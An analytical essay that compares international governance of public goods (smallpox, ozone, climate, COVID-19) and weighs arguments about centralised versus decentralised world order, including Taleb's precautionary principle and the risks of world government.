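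Foege's work was part of an 18-country American programme in West and central Africa, which the US aid agency first planned as a measles control programme. D. A. Henderson, who directed the WHO's campaign, recalls in Healio (2013) that Foege and local staff found smallpox much less contagious than many people believed, and that studies in Pakistan confirmed this. The region had its last case in May 1970, about three and a half years after field work began, although Nigeria fought a civil war for most of that time. By 1973 only five countries still had the disease. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost \$23 million a year from 1967, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of that.

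Smallpox eradication is therefore a good example of combining a common goal, shared money and common standards with a method found locally. A purely local effort could have cleared Ogoja but not kept it clear, since the virus would have come back from elsewhere. A centre that insisted on its own plan would have kept trying to vaccinate 80% of the population. In the campaign's last stages in South Asia, however, some teams broke into houses and vaccinated people who were resisting.

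The WHO's campaigns against malaria and polio were less successful than its campaign against smallpox. It launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, built it around spraying houses with the insecticide DDT, and gave up the goal in 1969 as mosquitoes became resistant and money ran short. The polio campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, but the wild virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. All three diseases are weakest-link problems, and the WHO led all three campaigns.

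### The ozone layer

The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy it. The damage depends on the world's total emissions, so protecting the layer is a summed public good, and states are tempted to leave the cuts to others. Yet every country eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has eliminated nearly 99% of the substances it covers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

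The protocol's first binding schedule required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later meetings changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Poorer countries got about ten more years. If members cannot agree on a faster schedule for a substance already on the list, a two-thirds majority can impose one on everyone, including the countries that voted against it. They have never had to use this power, but it is one of the few cases in which sovereign states have agreed that others may outvote them on industrial policy.

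The members also agreed to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. The earlier example of twenty states shows what this can do. Each state pays 10 for an action that is worth 1 to every state, so acting costs it 9 on balance. Now suppose that members don't trade with outsiders and that each broken trade link costs both sides 1. If $m$ of the other nineteen states are members, a state that joins loses 9 plus its $19-m$ links with outsiders, and a state that stays out loses its $m$ links with members. Joining is better when

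$$9+(19-m)<m,$$

which means when $m$ is greater than 14. Below that number members would rather leave, but once fifteen states are in, the remaining five want to join, and no central authority has to punish anyone. The hard part is reaching fifteen. Montreal's negotiators helped by delaying the start until at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified.

A fund that rich countries pay into gave poorer countries another reason to join the Montreal Protocol. From 1991 it covered their extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India joined only after the other members had agreed to create the fund. It has spent more than \$4 billion, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

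#### What the measurements show

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates assume that governments keep their current policies (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C*). The Antarctic hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO's latest bulletin (WMO 2026). At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010.

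One mild year proves little, because weather strongly affects the ozone hole. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes this year's greater ozone loss to weather and says long-term recovery is still on track. Outside the Antarctic, the 2022 assessment on NOAA's site found only limited evidence of recovery since 1996 and had low confidence in it. The evidence that the treaty cut emissions is much stronger than the evidence that ozone has already recovered.

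The regime has also caught cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell back within about two years, after the Chinese government cracked down. The regime still has gaps. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research finding rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, and warns that these and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

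#### An easier problem than it looks

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing out CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth more than sixty times the cost, mostly through fewer skin cancers, even if no other country did the same. On that estimate, the United States had no incentive to free-ride. A few firms made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes.

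Some of those substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues point out that the ozone regime encouraged their use for decades while the climate regime was trying to cut them. Nobody had the authority to settle the conflict. The ozone treaty's members agreed to phase down HFCs in the 2016 Kigali Amendment.

### The climate

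A stable climate is also a summed good, but cutting greenhouse gases means changing how people heat homes, travel, farm and make steel. Governments first tried something like the Montreal approach. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries took on negotiated targets that averaged about 5% below their 1990 emissions by 2008–12, while developing countries had no targets. The talks took three years, the treaty took another eight to enter into force, and the United States never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by withdrawing, as Canada announced it would in 2011. Most of the countries that stayed met their targets, but global emissions kept rising.

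The Paris Agreement of 2015 reversed the method. Each country writes its own pledge, updates it every five years and reports on progress, and there is no penalty for falling short. Cihon and colleagues describe this as a deliberate weakening, which let an American president join without a Senate vote. It succeeded in getting countries to sign. UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* lists 194 parties as of 27 January 2026, the day the United States left for the second time. Iran, Libya and Yemen are the only other countries outside the agreement. The Trump administration has also announced that it will leave the UN climate convention, under which countries negotiated both Kyoto and Paris, with the exit due in 2027.

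The combined effect of the pledges is less impressive. About two-thirds of countries have submitted new ones, according to the October 2026 edition of the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly comparison, as reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

| Cut in world emissions, from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries keep their new pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
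| Needed to keep warming below 2 °C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to keep the peak under about 1.8 °C and return to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Countries have promised between a quarter and a third of the 2035 emissions cut needed for the most ambitious path still available. UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid overshooting 1.5 °C. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports UNEP's forecasts of warming by 2100 as 2.6 °C if countries keep all their pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent research project Climate Action Tracker, gives 2.6 °C and 2.7 °C for the same scenarios and finds that action has essentially stalled for five years.

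Defenders of the Paris Agreement point out that forecasts of warming have fallen from more than 4 °C to less than 3 °C in ten years, as renewable energy and electric vehicles spread and became cheaper (Cogswell 2026, *What the Paris Agreement Was Built to Do*). It is hard to say how much credit the agreement deserves, because solar power was getting cheaper before 2015. The trend fits Ostrom's argument that people will cut emissions where doing so also benefits them locally. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean sources met all of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. But according to UNEP, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes over the past decade, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

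The American exit shows one way in which a summed good is resilient. Anne Olhoff, the lead author of UNEP's report, expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1 °C of warming by the end of the century. That is a serious harm for one country to cause, but other countries' emissions cuts still limit warming. If the United States had left the smallpox campaign and let the virus circulate at home, it could have undone the entire campaign.

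#### Consensus in Antalya

The climate convention's members have never agreed on rules for voting, so they decide by consensus. This year's summit, in the Turkish city of Antalya, ended two days late on 22 November with agreement on 36 agenda items but no overall pact, because of a dispute over fossil fuels (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, say the European Union threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, which many developing countries would not accept. They write for Third World Network, which takes the developing countries' side, and European delegates would no doubt give a different account. Either way, a few governments were enough to stop the pact. The summit also failed to agree on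 how the convention should make decisions.

Chatterjee and Kung also report complaints about the EU's border charge on carbon-intensive imports. The Montreal Protocol used trade measures too, but the EU designed this one alone and charges poorer exporters without a fund to help them switch to cleaner production.

### COVID-19

The Covid-19 pandemic posed several types of problem. Stopping an outbreak early is a weakest-link problem, and the world failed at it. On 20 January 2020, China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, weeks after doctors in Wuhan had begun to suspect it. The WHO declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert at the time, on 30 January. It could advise governments but could not inspect a country without its consent or force any government to prepare, and many did little until March.

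After that, countries chose different policies. New Zealand closed its border, eliminated the first wave and had no more deaths than usual in 2020. Peru imposed one of the strictest lockdowns in the world and had one of the highest death rates. Sweden kept its restrictions light and had a much higher death rate than its Nordic neighbours in the first year, but over three years its excess deaths were among the lowest in Europe. Trial and error needs this kind of variety, but governments had trouble learning from it because the countries also differed in age, housing, hospitals and luck. Some of the most useful knowledge came from a centrally run experiment. Britain's health service enrolled thousands of hospital patients in one trial with a common protocol. By June 2020 the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, a result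 that doctors everywhere could use.

Developing a vaccine is close to a best-shot good, and for COVID-19 it went very well. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Firms and governments backed many designs at once, with no world body choosing among them, and some failed, including both of Merck's. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this was a polyarchy, where a good project needs only one backer. That suited a search in which one success was worth far more than several failures cost. Public money still mattered a great deal, because the American and European governments ordered huge quantities before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

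Vaccine distribution went badly. COVAX, a scheme that the WHO ran with two vaccine organisations, was meant to buy doses for everyone and share them out by need, but rich countries signed their own contracts first. Then India, home of COVAX's main supplier, stopped most exports in March 2021 to deal with its own outbreak. COVAX delivered less than half of the two billion doses it had planned for that year, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An authority with power over exports could have distributed the doses better, but people might not have wanted it to choose the vaccine or set a single global lockdown policy.

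The WHO's members tried to repair some of this with a Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of talks. The vote in committee was 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions. Drug makers that join a scheme for sharing virus samples would set aside 20% of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests for the WHO and donate at least half of that share. But the negotiators left the scheme's rules to an annex, and countries can sign the agreement only after the members adopt that annex. The agreement then takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. It also explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

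The United States, long the WHO's largest contributor, gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later. The remaining members approved a budget of \$4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed. The organisation now has somewhat broader formal support but less money.

### Five criteria

Cihon and colleagues drew their criteria from the history of such regimes, and these cases are a fair test of them.

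Political power is an argument for centralisation. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties began to avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. But that influence has also made it harder to build a strong central institution for the environment. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans date from 1987, eight years before the WTO existed, and negotiators today might not dare to propose them.

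Efficiency and participation are also arguments for a single body. There are hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports. A small country cannot send experts to all of them, so a fragmented system can leave out the states that decentralisation is supposed to empower.

Slowness and brittleness count against centralised governance. Trade talks in 1947 took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26% among 19 countries, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to cut them by 38% among 125. The number of countries doesn't fully explain the delay, since governments agreed the Montreal Protocol only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. Centralised governance is brittle because if a central body breaks or falls under the influence of a special interest, everything that depends on it suffers. Cihon and colleagues cite corporate influence on the WHO during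 the 2009 flu pandemic. The WTO's appeals court is a better example. It stopped working in December 2019, just before their paper came out, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing country could then stall a case by appealing. A fragmented system would fail this completely only if all its parts failed together.

Global agreements often face a trade-off between breadth (many members) and depth (strict rules). An agreement that covers a quarter of the world's emissions and cuts them by 20% reduces the total by as much as one that covers all emissions and cuts them by 5%. Kyoto leaned towards depth and Paris towards breadth. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body will usually have to sacrifice one or the other, but the ozone regime achieved both by starting with modest cuts and tightening them as more countries joined.

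**Forum shopping**, taking an issue to whichever body suits you, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved intellectual property to the WTO from a UN body that favoured developing countries, despite developing countries' protests. Campaigners against landmines left slow UN talks and won a treaty banning the weapons in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and five European countries on or near Russia's border have since announced their withdrawal.

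For AI, Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advise governments to watch whether existing bodies begin to coordinate by themselves. There has been a small case of this: an international panel on AI, still under negotiation when they wrote, opened in 2020 and later merged with the OECD's work. In late 2026 the field is still fragmented, and no global body can inspect an AI developer or order it to stop. The UN created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance in 2025, but neither can make rules. The EU has a binding law for its own market, and the Council of Europe has a treaty that countries outside Europe can join.

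### Does the type of good predict success?

| Case | Type of public good | What the centre did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Weakest-link | Goal, money, vaccine standards | Eradicated by 1980 |
| Malaria, 1955–69 | Weakest-link | Goal, money, a standard method | Abandoned |
| Ozone | Summed | Binding schedules, trade bans, a fund | Nearly 99% phased out |
| Climate | Summed | Targets for some, then voluntary pledges | A quarter to a third of the needed cut pledged |
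| COVID-19 vaccine development | Best-shot | Very little | Success within a year |
| COVID-19 vaccine sharing | Partly summed | Joint buying, no power over exports | Under half the first-year goal |

The type of good does not predict success by itself. Two weakest-link problems ended in opposite ways, and so did two summed ones. Centralisation does not predict it either, since the malaria campaign had a strong centre and failed, while the vaccine race had almost none and succeeded. The type of good seems more useful for predicting what kind of centre a problem needs. Best-shot problems needed money and competition, smallpox needed someone to help the countries that could not manage alone, and ozone needed a way to make staying out of the agreement expensive.

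Success was more closely related to how little a solution cost each country compared with what that country gained. Smallpox had an effective vaccine and no animal host, and CFCs had substitutes. Malaria and fossil fuel emissions were harder to deal with, because mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides and most of the economy runs on fossil fuels.

Governments may accept strong rules more readily where the problem is easy, which makes it hard to credit the institutions for success. Strong institutions would then succeed more often even if they made no difference, just as autonomy can seem to cause civil war when the most troubled countries are the ones that grant it. The ozone regime partly fits this explanation. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, contained no binding cuts, and the rules became strict as substitutes became available.

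The Montreal Protocol was a harder case for India and China, which expected to pay more and gain less than the United States. The American estimate of a sixtyfold return did not apply to them. They joined after the fund promised to cover their costs and while the trade bans threatened their exports. This order of events is better evidence than the overall success rate that the design mattered, though it comes from one treaty. The table's six cases cannot cover all twelve combinations of three types of good, stronger or weaker centres, and easy or hard problems.

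## What it would take to justify a general claim

Several writers generalise from a few cases to all complex systems. Borders, in *What's So Great About Polycentricity?*, says at the outset that breaking up power makes society "more antifragile". Astral Codex Ten criticises Taleb for doing the same in *Antifragile*, asserting without argument that Spartan soldiers are antifragile and bloggers are fragile. The reviewer, a blogger, replies that one gap in the ranks could doom the Spartans, while his own readership rose sharply in every recent crisis.

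Roberts (2025), in *The temptation and danger of centralisation*, describes a century of reformers who favoured central rule and promised that leaders at the top would see more, decide faster and avoid senseless compromises. In his view, they were running an experiment whose result they could not know. He names the United States, India, China and the Soviet Union as large systems that centralised and developed serious problems. But he does not compare them with similar countries that stayed decentralised, so his examples don't show that they would have done better without centralising.

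### The argument from nature

Many people who favour decentralisation appeal to nature. Written out in full, their argument runs like this:

1. Complex systems in nature have no central ruler.
2. These systems last a long time.
3. They last because they have no central ruler.
4. The world order is a complex system of the same kind.
5. So the world order will last longer without a central ruler.
6. We ought to choose the arrangement that lasts longest.
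7. So the world ought not to have a central ruler.

People usually leave out steps 3 and 6, which are the hardest to defend.

Forests and oceans have no ruler, as step 1 says, but a mammal has a brain and a heart and dies within minutes if either stops. *Cambrian Governance* describes how independent single cells came under shared governance and became the first animals because they did better together. Cancer starts when a cell goes back to multiplying for itself. Someone who wanted a world state could therefore argue from nature too, but that argument would also have a weakness, because an animal's cells are almost genetically identical and so share an interest in its survival, while states have no such shared interest.

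Step 2 is true of many ecosystems, but we mostly see the systems that survived. Suppose 1,000 systems arose without a centre and 10% lasted, while 20 arose with a centre and 50% lasted. Of the 110 survivors, 91% would have no centre, even though systems with a centre were five times as likely to last.

Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* contrasts systems that keep improving, such as biospheres and industries with many competing firms, with systems that decay, such as organisms, ageing firms, legal codes, large software systems and empires. The essay does not settle which group a world government would belong to. Its account of software suggests that the number of decision-makers may not be what matters. Software decays because each change ties together parts that used to be separate, until further changes become too difficult. Industries with competing firms also usually operate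 under one country's laws.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) suggest in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that nature lasts partly because oceans, deserts, mountains and rivers stop most disturbances from spreading. Hardly any disturbance therefore affects the whole planet. Mass extinctions are millions of years apart, and may have happened when meteor strikes and volcanoes sent gas, ash and dust around the world through the air and the sea. These extinctions show up more strongly in the fossil record of marine animals than in that of plants and land insects. That fits the explanation because the oceans are connected, but marine animals also leave more fossils.

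This explanation is about barriers, not rulers, so it doesn't support step 3. It also raises a problem for step 4. Taleb and his co-authors say that modern transport has removed many natural barriers, so that diseases, invasive species and financial crises now spread across the globe. If they are right, a world of sovereign states is already unlike the natural systems in the argument, and it became so without a world government. Growing complexity doesn't necessarily favour decentralisation, either. Adam Day, who heads a United Nations University research centre, responds to it by proposing more adaptive *global* governance, as Dahl explains in *The Forever Crisis*.

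Natural selection also needs many competitors. It improves the species in a forest because variants compete and the failures disappear, and towns can similarly learn from one another's policies. But there is only one world order, so a good one cannot emerge by selection among many.

The Earth wasn't selected for durability either. Taleb and colleagues treat the planet's survival through trillions of natural variations over three billion years as strong statistical evidence of durability. However, people can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived. If life began on 1,000 planets and lasted three billion years on only ten, the inhabitants of those ten would all see an unbroken record, although the chance of survival was 1%. Taleb and colleagues themselves warn against this kind of inference, comparing it to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player lived.

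### From states to the world

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a world government has arguably never existed, although some scholars think one is emerging from the global economy. Anyone who predicts how stable a world government would be must therefore extrapolate from states. Even the most populous state, India, has less than a fifth of the world's people. A bigger problem may be that a world government would have no neighbours, whereas nearly every state on record had neighbours that could invade it, lend to it, take in its refugees or show its citizens a better way to live.

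It is hard to say which way this biases the evidence. Overcoming Bias cites a 2023 analysis by Marten Scheffer and others, who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. A world government might age in the same way. But invaders destroyed many of those states, and a world government would face no invaders. It would also have no neighbours to help it recover.

*A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online discussion, shows how people argue about this question without evidence. One speaker claims that large organisations tend towards dysfunction and that only competition keeps them working, so a world government would decay. The other thinks a well-designed one could survive without competitors. A reader challenges both, saying the forces that keep the United States government stable are almost entirely internal. The author answers that, without foreign rivals, the country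 would probably break into smaller states in the long run.

Japan's history is some evidence against the idea that a government without active rivals soon collapses. Its Tokugawa rulers severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s and stayed in power until 1868, with very little war. But Japan fell behind in military technology, and the regime fell 15 years after American warships arrived in 1853. The regime was also only partly centralised, because it left about 260 regional lords in charge of their own domains. A general claim would require comparing many isolated states with similar states that had close rivals.

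Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, extrapolate from trends. World trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022, and international institutions multiplied. They infer that if a world system of governance is likely to emerge at all, it will probably do so within a few centuries. But such trends can reverse, as the US withdrawals from the WHO and the Paris Agreement show.

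Even if a world government would be stable once it existed, creating it might be disastrous. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that only a revolution could create a European federation, and that it might do "more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The same objection applies to breaking up large states. More than 100,000 people died in the wars that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia. Anyone making a general claim about stability has to specify whether it covers only the finished arrangement or also the transition to it.

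### What could count against each side

Taleb and Treverton call Syria's calm before 2011 "pseudo-stability". In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Taleb dismissed some 60 changes of government in Italy as noise and called Saudi Arabia a prime case of the calm before the storm, without saying when the storm would come. A defender of decentralised governance who reads cases this way can explain any outcome.

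| What happened | Example | What a defender can say |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, then collapse | Syria | The calm hid fragility |
| Calm, then more calm | Saudi Arabia | The storm has not come yet |
| Turmoil, then survival | Italy | The turmoil was harmless or useful |
| Turmoil, then collapse | Lebanon | The turmoil was too severe, or debt was the real cause |

The same difficulty affects Taleb's dispute with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that war has declined. According to Astral Codex Ten, Taleb compares the frequent small wars of the past to controlled burns in a forest. He thinks that alliances and the United Nations prevent small wars but lead to an occasional enormous one. On this view, decades without a world war could be a sign of growing danger. But historians could check one implication of the idea, that regions with many small wars should have had fewer large ones. Europe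 does not seem to support the idea, because its frequent wars in the sixteenth century did not prevent the Thirty Years War.

Falkenblog's *Taleb Mishandles Fragility* (2012) makes the related complaint that Taleb's equation for fragility contains parameters that nobody can check, because he also holds that nobody can estimate the probabilities of rare events. This objection doesn't apply to his test for accelerating harm, which doesn't require those probabilities.

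Taleb and Treverton also describe their evidence in two ways that don't fit together well. According to their article's summary, the best indicator of a country's future is recent moderate volatility. But they also say that the best warning signs lie in a country's structure and not in historical data, and a record of volatility is historical data. The structural claim is easier to test because researchers can measure features such as debt and control over taxes before a crisis.

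A testable version of the claim would define its terms in advance. For example, someone might claim that, among countries with similar incomes, populations and neighbours, decentralised ones are half as likely as centralised ones to suffer a disaster in the next twenty years. They could count a country as decentralised if its regions raise at least a third of all taxes, and define a disaster as a civil war or a fall of a fifth in output per person.

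To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 200 countries in each group, and the world has only about 195. Two twenty-year periods would provide just enough cases if the groups were equal in size and disasters struck countries independently. A larger effect would require fewer cases. If the rate among decentralised countries were 5%, about 73 countries in each group would be enough. Researchers could take the cases from past records, provided they chose their definitions before looking at the results.

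The case for centralised rule is often unfalsifiable too. Roberts describes how the European Union has responded to most of its recent crises by giving Brussels more authority. If someone treats every crisis under a weak centre as proof that it needs more power, and every success as proof that its power works, no evidence could count against their theory.

Jebari and Adler define a "world system of governance" as global institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, have legitimate authority to settle disputes, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system would make the world safer almost by definition, since institutions that didn't reduce the risk of war wouldn't qualify. To argue that it would last, they mainly report that several theorists think so. But these theorists have different arrangements in mind, from Wendt's world state to Deudney's joint controls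 on weapons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is also compatible with a long calm, since the next invention could always be dangerous. But his claim is conditional, which people often miss. In a forum discussion, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a commenter objects to the reading that Bostrom simply recommends mass surveillance, and says Bostrom calls it necessary only if someone invents a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions. Bostrom also says that the reason for stronger global governance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

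Supporters of centralised rule could also make a testable prediction, for example that laboratories under binding international inspection will have half as many escapes of dangerous viruses over twenty years as similar laboratories under voluntary rules. The prediction would fail if the two groups had equally many escapes.

### Who has to prove what

Since tests like these are slow, each side has reason to demand that the other prove its case first. House puts the burden on anyone who wants more centralised power, and says he derives this rule from the nature of complex systems, not from his examples. But someone who fears pandemics or nuclear war more than clumsy national policies could put the burden on those who favour decentralisation.

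Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read, Douady, Joseph Norman and Bar-Yam set out a more precise rule in their 2014 paper. Under their precautionary principle, people should not take an action suspected of risking severe, worldwide harm unless its proposers can show with near scientific certainty that it is safe. The principle covers only ruin, meaning irreversible harm to the whole system. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle other risks.

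Their reason is that small risks of ruin add up. If an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying civilisation, doing it once may seem reasonable. After 10,000 such actions, the chance that one of them has destroyed it is 63%, and after 30,000 it is 95%. They also argue that ruin lasts forever and so does infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

Taleb and his co-authors apply this principle to genetically modified crops, because the crops' genes can spread to wild plants and nobody could recall them. They don't apply it to nuclear power in small amounts, because even a terrible accident would stay local. Many scientists reject their conclusion about the crops. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no good evidence that the genetically modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and his co-authors would answer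 that years without a disaster cannot establish safety when the possible harm is ruin.

The principle favours barriers that let people experiment locally without endangering everyone else. It also favours removing the cause of a threat over adding new interventions to ward it off, since these may create dangers of their own. A world government would be a very large new intervention, so the principle seems to favour a world of separate states.

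But separate states have had nuclear weapons only since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, so this arrangement lacks the long safety record of a natural system. Even if the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 1%, there would have been a 46% chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since then. The principle therefore also gives a reason to change the present arrangement.

A ban on a crop that spreads by itself fails if one country keeps planting it, so a central authority has to enforce it everywhere. House accepts this for climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. He wants the highest level of government to prohibit the dangerous behaviour uniformly but leave people free to choose among the safe alternatives. A government might cap emissions, for instance, without telling anyone whether to build solar panels or nuclear plants.

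If both arrangements carry some risk of ruin, treating ruin as infinitely bad makes it impossible to choose between them, because a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss has the same infinite expected loss as a one-in-two chance. Choosing requires comparing how likely each ruin is and how hard it would be to reverse.

Suppose separate states have a 0.2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that ends civilisation. A world authority cuts this to 0.1% but adds a 0.15% yearly chance of worldwide tyranny.

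| Arrangement | Risk of irreversible disaster per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Separate states | 0.2% | 18% |
| World authority, if no tyranny ever falls | 0.25% | 22% |
| World authority, if half of such tyrannies later fall | 0.175% | 16% |

The better choice depends on how long we assume tyrannies last, even with every other number unchanged. The table also treats permanent tyranny as being as bad as the end of civilisation, which many people would dispute. Nobody has good estimates for the table's figures. Jebari and Adler quote the philosopher Toby Ord's guess that humanity has about a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century, and they admit that it is hard to predict how far a world system would reduce such risks.

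### Stable for whom

Proof that an arrangement lasts longer would not show that people ought to adopt it. Step 6 of the argument from nature is a moral claim. Taleb and his co-authors deny that they take their values from nature, and say they respect it only for its record of what works. They aim to make systems as close to immortal as possible, while accepting that individuals die. This aim makes sense for humanity as a whole, because extinction would end everything that people value. It makes less sense for a particular constitution or world order, which is valuable mainly for what it does for the people who live under it.

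Unjust arrangements can be very stable. Slavery lasted nearly 250 years in what became the United States, and it took a civil war to end it. If we judged societies only by how long they kept their rules, we would have to count this in slavery's favour.

House thinks local autonomy must not extend to basic rights, partly because a group such as the Ku Klux Klan can dominate a small city more easily than a whole nation. But central governments can also impose injustice on places that reject it. For example, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials to help slave owners recover people who had escaped to free states.

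The idea that a system learns from the failure of its parts raises a similar problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, Taleb admires city-states partly because some of them die and the rest improve. But the citizens of a failed city-state may lose their savings or their lives while strangers benefit. Taleb himself has a rule against this, quoted in LibraryCat's *Antifragile*: "Thou shalt not have antifragility at the expense of the fragility of others". House also rejects any form of social Darwinism, the view that societies should let the weak fail.

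People could satisfy Taleb's rule by compensating those who lose. Suppose ten provinces try different banking laws, and one law ruins savers and costs its province 20. If the lesson is worth 3 to each of the other nine, they gain 27 and could repay the loss with 7 to spare. But once they have learned the lesson, they have no selfish reason to pay. The ruined savers will get their money back only if the provinces agreed beforehand to share such losses and someone can enforce the agreement.
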